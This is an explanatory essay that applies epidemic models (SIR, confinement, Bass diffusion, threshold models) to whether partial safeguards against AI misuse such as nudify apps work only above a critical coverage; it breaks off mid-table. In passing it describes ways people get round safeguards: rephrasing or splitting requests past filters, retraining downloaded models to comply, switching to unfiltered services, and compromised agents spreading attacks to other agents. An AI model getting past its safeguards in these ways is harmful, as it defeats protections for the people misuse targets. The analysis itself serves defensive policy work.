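# Do partial safeguards against AI misuse work only above a critical level of coverage?

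## Safeguards, spread and the reproduction number

Safeguards against AI misuse are measures that stop people from using AI systems to cause harm, or make it harder. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to explain how to build a weapon, a filter on an image generator, a ban on an abusive account and the removal of an app from a store. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines misuse as the deliberate use of generative AI to carry out or assist actions that may cause harm, together with attacks on the AI systems themselves. The definition excludes accidents and malfunctions. Marchal and colleagues collected 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, most of which involved features that were open to anyone and took little technical skill to use.

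Almost every safeguard is partial, reaching some users, services or copies of a model and missing others. "Nudify" apps, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, are a typical case. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found more than 100 of them in Apple's and Google's app stores in January 2026, and each company then removed more than two dozen (*Dangerous by Design*). After a later round of searches, Apple removed another 15 and Google seven. In November 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that researchers had uncovered a network of over 400 nudify apps and websites. Apple removed 19 apps (AppleInsider, *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network*, 2026), which is under 5% of the network, though Apple has no power over websites or Google's store.

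A removal on that scale might reduce misuse in proportion to the share of tools removed, or misuse might recover each time until the removals cover enough of the supply. Epidemiologists have an exact version of the second idea, in which an outbreak of infectious disease shrinks only if protection covers more than a calculable share of the population. Whether this applies to AI misuse depends first on what is spreading.

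### What spreads, and how to count it

Here, a misuse spreads when those already engaged in it cause others to take it up. For example, a student shows classmates an app, a forum member posts a prompt that gets past a chatbot's refusals, or a compromised AI agent (a program that acts on a user's behalf) sends other agents a message that compromises them too. People can also discover a misuse through an advertisement or a search engine, without any contact with earlier users. Misuse may grow just as fast this way, but this is not contagion, so a threshold calculated for contagion does not apply.

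The closest equivalent to an epidemiologist's case count is the number of people who use a technique, which is hard to obtain. Mantzarlis and Lakatos (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that nudify services have an audience in the millions and earn up to $36 million a year. Traffic and income are only indirect measures of the number of users, since one person may visit many times.

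Tools in circulation are easier to count, but the count is less informative. Gangwar mentions an earlier batch of 38 apps with a combined 483 million downloads, so a store could delete most of the apps on a list with little effect on use, or cut use sharply by deleting three popular ones. Counting harmful outputs measures something different. Pandey reports in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse images online, found 6,310 AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. A rise like that could come from more offenders, from the same offenders producing more, or from better searching.

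When the misuse is an attack that copies itself, the cases to count are infected machines or agents. This kind of misuse most closely resembles disease, because each infection has an identifiable source and ends when someone cleans the machine.

### Kinds of safeguard

In *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) sorted possible defenses against AI-written propaganda by the stage at which they act: building the model, accessing it, distributing its output, or influencing the audience. They said many of these defenses would have a meaningful impact only if AI developers, social media companies and governments worked together, which is a loose form of the threshold claim. The table below covers the stages up to distribution. It draws on a taxonomy by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, on the *International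 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and on *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

| Safeguard | What it does | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Developers remove hazardous material before training, so that the model does not learn it. | Every copy of the model, hosted or downloaded |
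| Refusal training | Developers train the model to decline harmful requests. | Every copy, until someone retrains a downloaded one to comply |
| Input and output filters | Separate programs screen requests and answers and block the harmful ones. | The hosted service; anyone running a downloaded copy can switch them off |
| Monitoring and account bans | The provider looks for suspicious patterns of use over time and closes accounts. | The provider's own accounts |
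| Access limits | The provider admits only certain users, such as vetted researchers or people with a verified identity. | The provider's own service |
| Takedowns | App stores and hosting sites remove a tool or an altered model. | The sites that act; copies elsewhere survive |

The last column is about coverage, the share of users, services, copies or agents to which a safeguard applies. Coverage differs from efficacy, which is the fraction of attempts that the safeguard stops where it applies. For example, if 80 of a school's 100 pupils have had the measles vaccine, coverage is 80%. If the vaccine works in 95% of those who receive it, 76 pupils are protected. The other 24 are the 20 who did not get the vaccine and the four for whom it failed.

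AI safeguards fall short in both efficacy and coverage. Their efficacy is limited because users of a filtered service can sometimes still get a harmful answer by rephrasing a request or splitting it into harmless-looking steps, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A user who moves to an unfiltered service is no longer covered, however much the original filter improves.

### The SIR model

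The standard account of how an epidemic grows and ends goes back to a model that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. It divides a population of N people into three groups. The susceptible (S) have not become cases but could. The infected (I) are the current cases, who can pass the infection on. The removed are people who have recovered or otherwise stopped being cases and do not become cases again. When the model is applied to a type of AI misuse, the infected are the people now engaged in it, and the removed are those who have permanently lost interest or access. Epidemiologists usually write R for the removed group too, but here R stands only for the reproduction number, defined below.

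Two equations describe the flow between the groups:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

dS/dt is the rate at which S changes, measured here per day. β is the number of new cases one infected person would cause per day if everyone they met were susceptible. Only a share S/N of the people they meet are susceptible, so the I infected people together cause βSI/N new cases a day. Those newly infected people move from the susceptible group to the infected group, so the same term appears in both equations with opposite signs. The removal rate γ is the fraction of current cases that end each day.

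Suppose β is 0.3 and γ is 0.1. Early on, when nearly everyone is susceptible, 100 cases produce about 30 new ones a day while 10 end, so the total grows by 20. A case lasts ten days on average (1/γ) and causes 0.3 new cases a day, or three in all. The basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, is therefore 3. It is the average number of new cases that one case causes when nobody has protection. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) stresses that R0 depends on the population and its behavior as well as on the germ. The same jailbreak could therefore have a high R0 on a busy forum and a low one among people who seldom talk to each other.

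As the susceptible run out, each case finds fewer people to infect. The effective reproduction number, R, takes this into account; without any safeguard it equals R0 × S/N. Substituting it into the second equation gives

dI/dt = γI(R − 1)

and the sign of the right-hand side depends only on whether R is above or below 1. In the example the balance tips when a third of the population is still susceptible. At that point 100 cases create 10 new ones a day and 10 end. The same thing shows up if one counts in generations, each made up of the cases that the previous one caused. With R at 1.2, a hundred cases become 120, then 144, and about 620 by the tenth generation. With R at 0.8 they become 80, then 64, and about 11 by the tenth. Even this shrinking chain adds some 400 further cases before it dies out, so an R below 1 does not mean that misuse stops at once.

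A safeguard can lower R through either rate. Cadoni and Gaeta (2020), in *How long does a lockdown need to be?*, compared social distancing, which reduces β, with early detection and isolation, which raise γ. Blocking the sharing of a harmful tool roughly corresponds to the first, and a quick account ban or clean-up to the second. Their simulated epidemic, with an R0 of 6, peaked on day 35 and eventually infected 99.7% of the population. Halving β lowered R0 to 3, delayed the peak to day 82 and reduced the share infected at the peak from 53.5% to 30%, but 94% still caught the disease eventually. Doubling γ produced the same peak height and the same total, but the peak came on day 41. Both measures are examples of slowing, where R falls but initially stays above 1, so cases still grow. Suppression means holding R below 1 so that cases decline.

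### The critical coverage

How much coverage does suppression take? Assume a perfect safeguard, one with an efficacy of 100%, and let it cover a randomly chosen share c of the population before the misuse arrives. The people it covers can neither take up the misuse nor pass it on. A share 1 − c remains susceptible, so R starts at R0(1 − c), and this is below 1 only if

c > 1 − 1/R0

With an R0 of 3, the critical coverage is two thirds. Each case would have recruited three people, but the safeguard protects two of them on average, so each case leads to only one more. Even slightly higher coverage makes the misuse shrink, although almost a third of the population still has no safeguard. Vegvari and colleagues give the same 67% for COVID-19, with R0 at about 3. The critical coverage rises quickly with R0 at first, then more slowly. *Herd Immunity to Ebolaviruses Is Not a Realistic Target* lists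 75% for an R0 of 4, 80% for 5, 90% for 10 and 95% for 20.

An imperfect safeguard needs higher coverage than a perfect one. *Are the Objectives Proposed by the WHO for Routine Measles Vaccination Coverage* puts the share of people who must be immune at 83.3% for an R0 of 6, which requires 87.7% coverage with a vaccine that is 95% effective. The simple formula also assumes that people mix at random. Vegvari and colleagues cite an illustrative COVID-19 model in which differences in age and social contact lowered the threshold to 43%, and warn that R becomes a poor guide when cases are few or imported. Other versions of the model change the groups, for example by confining part of the population.

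### Three readings of the threshold claim

"It works only above a threshold" can mean that a safeguard has no effect below the critical coverage, that it brings no lasting decline below that coverage, or that total harm changes suddenly at the threshold. People confuse these meanings without noticing, and the SIR model supports only the one about lasting decline.

Lin, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying indirect and direct vaccination effects arising in the SIR model*, work with an equation for the final size Z, the share of the population that has ever been a case by the time the spread ends:

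Z = (1 − c)(1 − e^(−R0·Z))

The third column below gives the solution for an R0 of 3. The last column shows what would happen if the safeguard protected only the people it covers.

| Coverage | R at the start | Final size | Final size with direct protection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 94% | 94% |
| 1/3 | 2 | 53% | 63% |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 29% | 47% |
| 60% | 1.2 | 13% | 38% |
| 65% | 1.05 | 3% | 33% |
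| 2/3 | 1 | 0 | 31% |

Coverage below the threshold still helps, at least against anything that spreads this way. Half coverage is well below the critical two thirds, but it cuts the total from 94% to 29%. The reduction is more than proportional because the people the safeguard protects also can't recruit others. When R0 is only just above 1, the extra benefit can be very large. Lin and colleagues give an example with a population of 500,000 and an R0 of 1.2, where the critical coverage is about 17%. Vaccinating 10% lowers the number ever infected from 157,000 to 65,000, and most of the 92,000 people spared are unvaccinated.

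The formula 1 − 1/R0 establishes only the claim about lasting decline. At half coverage, R starts at 1.5 and cases grow from the first day. They eventually fall only because enough susceptible people have already become cases. Growth can resume if new people keep joining the population or former users become open to the misuse again. Above the critical coverage, a new introduction of the misuse fades out even if no one has been a case before.

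The table shows no sudden jump. The final size falls from 13% to 3% to zero as coverage approaches two thirds. Some of the confusion may come from the vocabulary of physics. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) compares the epidemic threshold to a phase transition, an abrupt change in the state of a system. A large outbreak abruptly becomes possible at the threshold, but its size can still grow smoothly from zero.

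A sudden jump requires complex contagion, in which a person's chance of taking something up depends on how many of their contacts already have. In simple contagion, each contact has an independent chance of passing it on. *Phase Transitions and Criticality in the Collective Behavior of Animals* (2022) notes that researchers generally assume behavior spreads by complex contagion, where the transition can be smooth or sudden. *Slightly generalized Generalized Contagion* (2017) derives a condition for one such model, in which the onset is sudden if two exposures are more than twice as likely to infect a person as one. Suppose one acquaintance who uses a nudify app has a 10% chance of drawing someone in. If two acquaintances act independently, the chance is 19%, which is less than double, and the onset stays smooth. If seeing two people use the app makes it feel normal and the chance rises to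 30%, which is more than double, a slight increase in exposure near the threshold can set off sudden and widespread uptake.

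## What the confinement model shows

The formula 1 − 1/R0 applies to a safeguard that covers certain people before the misuse arrives and keeps them covered permanently. Few AI safeguards do this. Someone who uses a filtered chatbot this month may find an unfiltered one by next month, then may lose it when a host takes it down. Coverage also shifted during the COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020, when people who stayed home one week went out to work or broke the rules the next.

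Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) modelled an epidemic under lockdown in *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*. They reported that lockdowns "inhibit infection spread only above a threshold". They use "inhibition" to mean suppressing the spread and "mitigation" to mean slowing it.

### Moving in and out of confinement

The SCIR model adds a fourth group, the confined (C), to the SIR model. Confined people could become cases, but no current case can reach them. Free susceptible people enter confinement at a rate q, which rises when rules are stricter. Confined people leave at a rate p, which includes both permitted exits, such as a nurse going to work, and defection.

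dS/dt = −βSI/N − qS + pC

dC/dt = qS − pC

dI/dt = βSI/N − γI

These are the SIR equations with two extra flows. If q is 0.05 per day, about 50 of every 1,000 free people enter confinement each day. For AI misuse, q would be the rate at which unprotected users come under a safeguard, and p the rate at which protected users escape it by switching services or learning a workaround.

While cases are rare, infection takes hardly anyone out of the susceptible population, so the βSI/N term barely affects S. Nearly everyone is then either free or confined. Writing s for the free share S/N, the confined share is 1 − s, and the first equation becomes

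ds/dt = p(1 − s) − qs = p − (p + q)s

The free share stops changing when as many people leave confinement as enter it, which happens at s = p/(p + q). Above that level more people enter than leave, so s falls, and below it s rises. If everyone is free when the lockdown begins, then after t days

s(t) = p/(p + q) + [q/(p + q)] × e^(−(p + q)t)

The second term is the distance still to go, and it shrinks toward zero at the rate p + q.

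A case can infect only free people, so the reproduction number at any moment is R0 × s. It therefore settles at

R = R0 × p/(p + q)

and from then on cases grow or shrink at the rate γ(R − 1), just as in the SIR model. Suppression requires R below 1, so the free share p/(p + q) must be below 1/R0. The confined share is the rest, so the condition is

q/(p + q) > 1 − 1/R0

This is the same critical coverage as for a vaccine, even though nobody has lasting protection. With an R0 of 3, two thirds of the population must be confined at any one time, but they can be different people each week. Almocera, González and Hernandez-Vargas (2024), in *Confinement tonicity on epidemic spreading*, found the same condition in a more detailed model, where people stop infecting others once they show symptoms. They compare the two flows to osmosis, the movement of water through a membrane.

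The condition can be rearranged as q > (R0 − 1) × p, which is easier to apply when people keep getting round a safeguard. If R0 is 3 and 2% of protected users find a way round the safeguard each week (p), it has to bring in more than 4% of the unprotected users each week (q). If R0 is 10, it has to bring in more than 18%.

The threshold exists only because people leave confinement. If p is zero, everyone is eventually confined and R falls to zero, however small q is. Castro and colleagues criticize an earlier model of COVID-19 for making quarantine irreversible. Even the weakest quarantine eventually stopped the disease in that model, which they call unrealistic. Analysts of AI safeguards can easily make the same error by counting account bans but ignoring the new accounts that banned users open. They would in effect be setting p to zero, and would expect even a weak policy to succeed.

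### A lockdown that falls short

Castro and colleagues fitted the model to Spanish case data and ran a simulation with the resulting parameters: β = 0.425, q = 0.062, p = 0.007 and a removal rate γ of 0.021, all per day. The remaining figures in this subsection are calculated from those published parameters.

R0 is 0.425/0.021, or about 20, far above the usual estimate of about 3 for COVID-19. This is mainly because a removal rate of 0.021 means that a case lasts 48 days on average. Castro and colleagues warn that fitted parameters also reflect whatever a simple model leaves out, so they need not match direct measurements. The example is therefore useful for showing the mechanism, but it is a poor guide to the biology of the virus.

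The confined share settles at 0.062/0.069, or about 90%. With an R0 of 20, suppression requires about 95%, so this lockdown fails to suppress the epidemic and R settles at about 2.05. But it greatly slows the spread, with cases doubling every 1.7 days at the start and every 31 days in the end.

If people leave confinement at a rate of 0.002 per day instead of 0.007, and the other three parameters stay the same, the confined share settles at 97%. That is enough for R to settle below 1, at 0.63. The table shows both lockdowns from their first day, assuming that cases stay rare throughout.

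| Days since the start | R, 90% lockdown | Cases double every | R, 97% lockdown | Cases double every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2 | 1.7 days | 20.2 | 1.7 days |
| 10 | 11.2 | 3.2 days | 11.0 | 3.3 days |
| 20 | 6.6 | 5.9 days | 6.1 | 6.5 days |
| 30 | 4.3 | 9.9 days | 3.5 | 13 days |
| 60 | 2.3 | 25 days | 1.05 | over 600 days |
| 90 | 2.1 | 30 days | 0.69 | they halve every 108 days |
| Eventually | 2.05 | 31 days | 0.63 | they halve every 90 days |

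For the first three weeks, case numbers are almost identical in the lockdown that will fail and the one that will succeed. After 30 days, current cases have multiplied by about 245 in the first and about 190 in the second. Both curves bend because the free share is falling toward its resting level in both lockdowns. Castro and colleagues therefore stress that the bend cannot show that an epidemic is coming under control, since it may only be a slowdown from fast to slower exponential growth. The long-run growth rate changes sign at the threshold.

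The second phase of growth may never become visible. If there are already many cases by the time the free share settles, the epidemic peaks because susceptible people start to run out. Someone who looked only at the peak could easily attribute it to the lockdown.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of q to p, but the number of cases also depends on how fast both flows are. If both rates in the 90% lockdown are doubled, the final R is still 2.05, but R reaches it about twice as quickly. Compared with a lockdown that confines 90% of people on the first day, the original version ends up with about 250 times as many cases at any later date, and the faster version with about 16 times as many. For a safeguard that takes weeks to reach its users, speed can matter more than a few extra points of coverage. Castro and colleagues recommend applying the strongest possible measures as early as possible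 if the aim is to minimize both infections and time in confinement.

### How the total responds to coverage

The growth rate shows whether cases are rising or falling, but not how many people will become cases before the spread ends. That total comes from the final-size equation, which gave 94%, 53% and 29% for an R0 of 3. Gog and Hollingsworth (2021) show in *Epidemic interventions* that eliminating time from the SIR equations gives this equation.

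On any day, a fraction βI/N of the susceptible people become cases, while cases end in a fraction γI/N of the whole population. The first fraction is always R0 times the second, whatever the number of current cases. Adding up over the whole outbreak, the logarithm of S falls by R0 × Z, where Z is the final size. A fraction e^(−R0·Z) of those who were susceptible at the start therefore escape. If a share c has perfect protection, the rest of the population supplies all the cases, so Z = (1 − c)(1 − e^(−R0·Z)). Dividing both sides by 1 − c gives

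z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

where z is the share of unprotected people who become cases and R is R0(1 − c), the reproduction number at the start. With half coverage and an R0 of 3, R is 1.5 and z is 58%. Only half the population is unprotected, so the total is 29%.

That calculation assumes that the same people stay protected throughout, but in the confinement model people take turns being protected. If they move in and out of confinement quickly compared with the pace of the epidemic, everyone is exposed for the same share of the time, and z applies to the whole population. With half coverage, 58% of the population is then infected in total, twice as many as with fixed protection. Cadoni and Gaeta also obtained 58% when they combined social distancing with early isolation to reduce R0 from 6 to 1.5, because those measures also lowered everyone's risk equally.

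The table compares the two kinds of coverage for an R0 of 3. Its last two columns show how many percentage points the total falls when coverage rises by one point.

| Coverage at any time | Total, same people covered | Total, people take turns | Gain per point, same people | Gain per point, taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 94% | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 1/3 | 53% | 80% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 1/2 | 29% | 58% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
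| 60% | 13% | 31% | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| 65% | 3% | 9% | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Above 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With fixed protection, each added percentage point of coverage prevents more than one percentage point of cases from the start, and nearly two just below the threshold. When people take turns being protected, the first points of coverage prevent few cases and the last ones prevent many. A filter that every user evades a third of the time is much closer to taking turns than to fixed protection, though the nominal coverage may be the same. Gog and Hollingsworth, who also modelled interventions that reduce transmission for everybody, found that strengthening a measure reduced the final size of the epidemic more than proportionally in the range they considered for COVID-19.

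Returns increase because of overdetermination, as Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues (2023) call it in *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures*. When a disease is widespread, someone who avoids catching it from one case usually catches it from another, so blocking a single transmission changes little. Roberts and colleagues derived the average number of other infections averted when one newly infected person isolates completely. Above the threshold, it is R′/(1 − R′), where R′ is the reproduction number at the end of the epidemic, after many people have become immune. By that formula, isolating one person averts 0.2 infections when R starts at 3, 1.7 when R starts at 1.5, and about 20 when R starts at 1.05.

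The same figures explain why protecting one more person at 65% coverage prevents nearly two cases on average. An unprotected person has only about a 9% chance of ever becoming a case, so protecting them seldom prevents a case directly. But each case prevented also prevents about 20 others, so the average is about 1.9 cases (9% of 21), nearly all of them among other people.

Past the threshold, a newly introduced misuse dies out, so further coverage does not reduce total cases as a share of a large population. It does shorten the chains of cases. A single introduced case leads to 1/(1 − R) cases on average, including itself, which is ten when R is 0.9 and two when R is 0.5. If new introductions are frequent, that difference may justify the extra coverage.

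### Starting late and stopping early

The analysis so far assumes that the safeguard is in place from the beginning, but AI safeguards often arrive after a misuse has become popular. Gog and Hollingsworth give a formula for the final size of an epidemic when a measure begins after some share of the population has already been infected. If R0 is 3, a measure that cuts transmission by 70% brings R below 1 even if everyone is susceptible. The formula then gives a final size of about 5% of the population if the measure begins when 1% have been infected, 27% if it begins at 10%, and 51% if it begins at 30%.

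In all three situations, cases decline from the day the measure begins. The extra harm comes from the people who are already cases that day, each of whom starts a shrinking but sometimes long chain of further cases. In the second situation, they make up 6.5% of the population. A safeguard can therefore be above the threshold and still leave a quarter of the population affected.

A successful lockdown leaves nearly the whole population as susceptible as before, so if it ends while any cases remain, R returns almost to R0. Almocera and colleagues warn that ending confinement abruptly would bring new waves of infection. For AI misuse, the equivalent is a provider that relaxes a filter once reports of abuse have fallen. If the filter was what kept R below 1, and people's interest in the misuse has not changed, the low number of reports is no evidence that removing the filter is safe.

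### Judging the threshold claim

The confinement model, like the SIR model, supports only one of the three readings of "it works only above a threshold", the one about lasting decline. Still, the claim that a safeguard has no effect below the critical coverage is roughly right in one situation. If people take turns being covered and R0 is 3, coverage of one third lowers the total only from 94% to 80%. Anyone who measured the results a few years later might reasonably conclude that the safeguard had hardly worked, and might abandon it just when more coverage would have started to make a larger difference.

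Above the threshold, the decline lasts only while p and q stay constant. A new workaround that doubles p can put a successful safeguard back below the threshold, even if the safeguard itself doesn't change.

Over a few months, outcomes just above and just below the threshold can also look similar. Suppose cases last ten days on average and R is 1.05 in one online community and 0.95 in another. After 100 days, 100 cases have become about 165 in the first and 61 in the second. That difference is real, but much smaller than the contrast between success and failure that the word "threshold" suggests.

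### What the model takes for granted

Both the SIR and the confinement model assume that people mix evenly, so that a case is equally likely to meet any free person. Nakamura, Grammaticos and Badoual (2020), in *Confinement strategies in a simple SIR model*, relax this a little by dividing the population into two fixed groups. One obeys confinement, imperfectly, while the other cannot or does not, and its infection rate may be much higher. Cases grow if

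aC + bU > 1

where C and U are here the confined and unconfined shares, and a and b are the numbers of new cases that one case would cause if everybody belonged to the one group or the other. Suppose a safeguard stops all spread among the 90% of users it covers, so that a is zero. If the other 10% are enthusiasts with a b of 12, bU is 1.2 and the misuse still grows. This is a serious worry for AI safeguards, since the people keenest on a misuse are probably also the most willing to look for an unfiltered tool. Random coverage, which the simple formula assumes, would be a lucky accident.

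The rates are also fixed in the model. In practice, β may fall as a novelty wears off or jump when someone turns a difficult technique into an easy app, and p may rise as workarounds become better known. Each change moves the threshold, so a level of coverage that is sufficient one year may be insufficient the next.

Another assumption is that people who stop being cases never become cases again. That is plausible for someone who has lost interest in a misuse, but much less plausible for someone who has lost an account. If former users are immediately open to the misuse again, it persists at the level where new cases balance those that end, which happens when the susceptible share is 1/R0. With a fixed share c protected, the share of the population engaged in the misuse at any time is then 1 − c − 1/R0. For an R0 of 3, that is 67% with no safeguard, 33% with coverage of one third and 17%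 with half coverage. It reaches zero at coverage of two thirds, the same threshold as before. However, the returns to coverage no longer increase, because each percentage point of coverage lowers current use by one percentage point.

A threshold also appears when healthy people are not confined. In *Epidemics with containment measures*, Bianconi and Krapivsky (2020) modeled the detection and isolation of cases by letting each infected person's infectiousness fall over time. They found that measures below the threshold slowed exponential growth but did not stop it. Suppose an abusive account draws in an average of 0.8 new users each week it stays open. If the provider closes half of the remaining accounts after each week, an account draws in 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 and so on, or 1.6 new users in all, and the abuse grows. The provider has to close more than 80% each week to bring that total below 1.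 Bianconi and Krapivsky also found that if infectiousness falls in proportion to one over the time since infection, or slower still, the total has no limit, and cases grow exponentially however low the initial infectiousness.

Finally, the equations leave out people who discover a misuse without contact with an earlier user, and who keep arriving however low R is.

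## Working out how a given misuse spreads

If people can discover a misuse without contact with current users, there may be no critical level of coverage. An analyst therefore has to work out how the misuse spreads before calculating one. People may take it up through contact with current users, from an outside source, in both ways, or only after enough others have done so. A partial safeguard has a different effect in each case.

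### Contact

When every case comes from an earlier one, the SIR threshold applies directly. Jailbreaks that circulate only in private chats spread this way, as do attacks that one compromised AI agent passes to the next. If the safeguard keeps R below 1, the misuse dies out and nothing restarts it.

Deciding who counts as infected takes some care when a behavior is spreading. *Threshold analysis of multi-group SIR models with heterogeneous mixing* (2026) applies the SIR model to online petitions. The infected are people who have signed and are urging others to sign. They join the removed when they stop promoting the petition, although their signatures remain. By the same logic, someone who uses a nudify app for a year but talks about it only in the first week is infectious for a week. Deleting the posts in which users recommend the app could bring R below 1 even if every current user kept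 using it. Cutting the average period of use from a year to a month would prevent a lot of harm, but it might not change R.

If a misuse spreads only by contact, any past growth in cases proves that R was above 1 at the time. An analyst can draw that conclusion from a rising count only after ruling out other routes.

### An outside source

Many people find AI tools through advertisements, search engines or products they already use. In early 2026, users of the social network X could get its built-in chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualized images of real people. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate of 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Users didn't need anyone to teach them a technique or send them a link, though many had presumably seen what others were making.

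The marketing scholar Frank Bass combined discovery and imitation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), which tests a model of first purchases against sales data for eleven products. Let F be the share of the target group that has adopted the product so far. Those who have not yet adopted it do so at the rate a + bF, where a is outside influence, such as advertising, and b is imitation of earlier adopters. (Marketing texts write these as p and q, the letters used above for the flows out of and into confinement.) Only the share 1 − F is left to adopt, so

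dF/dt = (a + bF)(1 − F)

Nobody gives up the product in this model. As long as a is above zero, the right-hand side stays positive until F reaches 1, and *The Bass Model*, a teaching text, accordingly defines the target group as people who will all adopt eventually. Solving the equation from F = 0 gives the time until half of them have done so:

ln(2 + b/a) / (a + b)

*Product Adoption and Diffusion* lists average values between 0.0007 and 0.03 for outside influence (a) and between 0.38 and 0.53 for imitation (b). The table uses a = 0.01 and b = 0.4 per year and shows the effect of a safeguard that halves one or both for everybody.

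| Safeguard | Adopters after 5 years | Half have adopted after | 90% have adopted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 9.1 years | 14.4 years |
| Halves outside influence | 8% | 10.9 years | 16.3 years |
| Halves imitation | 8% | 14.7 years | 25.0 years |
| Halves both | 4% | 18.2 years | 28.8 years |

An AI app could run through the same curve in weeks, but the proportions would be similar. Halving both rates doubles every waiting time, and cutting both by 90% multiplies it by ten. There is no critical level of coverage beyond which adoption stops. After five years, however, evaluators would find about 70% fewer users than without the safeguard, and could easily mistake the delay for suppression. Delay is still valuable because it spares victims for years, and better defenses may arrive in the meantime.

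The result is different if the safeguard protects some people completely and permanently. If a share c is protected, the share who eventually use the tool is 1 − c, so each percentage point of coverage prevents one percentage point of use. Protecting one person doesn't prevent anyone else's use, because everyone left unprotected would eventually have found the tool anyway.

### A mixture of the two

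Most misuse probably has both an outside source and some contact between users, and unlike the adopters in the Bass model, users also stop. Hill, Rand and colleagues (2010), in *Infectious Disease Modeling of Social Contagion in Networks*, put all three processes into one model. If I is now the share of the population engaged in the misuse, and people who stop can start again,

dI/dt = (a + bI)(1 − I) − γI

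Without an outside source, a is zero, and the misuse persists only if b/γ is above 1. Hill and colleagues point out that any positive a removes this threshold, because new cases keep appearing even when nobody passes the behavior on.

In this numerical example, the unit of time is the average period of engagement, so γ is 1. Without a safeguard, b is 2. A safeguard that blocks a share c of all transmission between users reduces b to 2(1 − c), so the critical coverage is 50%. If there is an outside source, it leads 5% of non-users to take up the misuse per unit of time (a = 0.05). Setting dI/dt to zero gives the share of the population engaged in the long run.

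| Coverage | No outside source | Source that the safeguard does not affect | Source that the safeguard reduces equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 52% | 52% |
| 25% | 33% | 39% | 38% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 15% |
| 75% | 0 | 8% | 2% |
| 90% | 0 | 6% | 0.6% |

The source hardly matters when there is no safeguard, because contact produces nearly all the cases. It matters most at the old threshold, where it raises the level from an expected zero to 20%. A small source therefore smooths the sharp bend in the curve. More coverage always helps, and there is no exact point at which the safeguard begins to work.

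The reason is that each new arrival sets off a chain of cases, whose average length is the 1/(1 − R) given earlier. At 75% coverage, R is 0.5 and a chain averages two cases, so arrivals of 5% per unit of time would sustain a level of about 10%. The exact figure is 8%, because some of the people whom the source or other users might have drawn in are already engaged. Epidemiologists call such chains "stuttering chains". *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution* uses the term for outbreaks that always die out but keep restarting from an external source.

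When a source exists, a rising count is therefore weaker evidence that the safeguard has failed to break the chains. If the misuse in the last example starts from zero, it climbs to 8% of the population even though R stays below 1.

Chain length also gives a simple way to estimate R, because arrivals make up a share 1 − R of all cases. *Monitoring progress towards the elimination of measles in Iran* applies this to 2014 to 2016, when 21% of infections were caught abroad, which puts R at 0.79. A separate estimate from outbreak sizes gave 0.83. For an AI tool, the equivalent would be a survey asking users how they first found it. If 60% had found it through a search engine or an advertisement and 40% through another user, R would be about 0.4.

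The estimate works only when cases are roughly steady, and it measures R after the number of susceptible people has fallen. In the example with a source and no safeguard, about 95% of new cases come from contact, which suggests an R of 0.95. But half the population is already engaged in the misuse by then, and R would be 2 in a population that had never encountered it. This estimate is therefore a fair guide to the needed coverage only while the misuse is still rare.

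Hill and colleagues used the Framingham Heart Study to estimate separately how often people become obese spontaneously and how often they do so through contact with obese people. The study has examined residents of a Massachusetts town for decades and recorded who their friends and relatives are. Among people who were not obese at one examination, the researchers compared the chance of being obese at the next with the number of obese contacts. Extrapolating to someone with no obese contacts gave a spontaneous rate of about 2% a year, and each obese contact added half a percentage point. About 4% of obese people stopped being obese each year. R0 was roughly 0.35, so contact alone could not have sustained the rise in obesity.

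At these rates, 42% of the population would be obese in the long run. Removing contagion would have lowered that by only about seven percentage points, while halving the spontaneous rate would have lowered it by 15. If a misuse has similar proportions, a safeguard aimed at sharing between users will have a limited effect even at full coverage, and removing advertisements or search results will reduce the misuse more. Researchers could in principle apply the method to AI misuse, but they would need repeated observations of the same people and their contacts. They could also mistake a shared influence for contagion, for instance if an advertising campaign reaches a whole school at once.

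### Social reinforcement

Some people join in only when enough others already have. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might break out. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two bring in a third, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 is replaced by someone with a threshold of 2, the window still breaks, but nobody else joins.

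In the original crowd, a safeguard that stopped one randomly chosen person from joining would shrink the riot from 100 participants to about 50 on average. If it stopped the person with a threshold of 40, for example, the 40 people with lower thresholds would riot, but no one else would join, because each of them needs at least 41 others to be rioting first.

That crowd is unusually fragile because the chain depends on exactly one person at every step. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25% of the crowd. For any distribution, the share of people taking part in the next round equals the share whose thresholds are at or below the current turnout. The table applies this rule to a large population with an average threshold of 25% and a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. In the table, the safeguard permanently prevents a random share of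 people from joining. In the last column, people also drop out when participation falls below their threshold.

| Coverage | Final participation if the safeguard comes first | Final participation if everyone has already joined |
|---|---|---|
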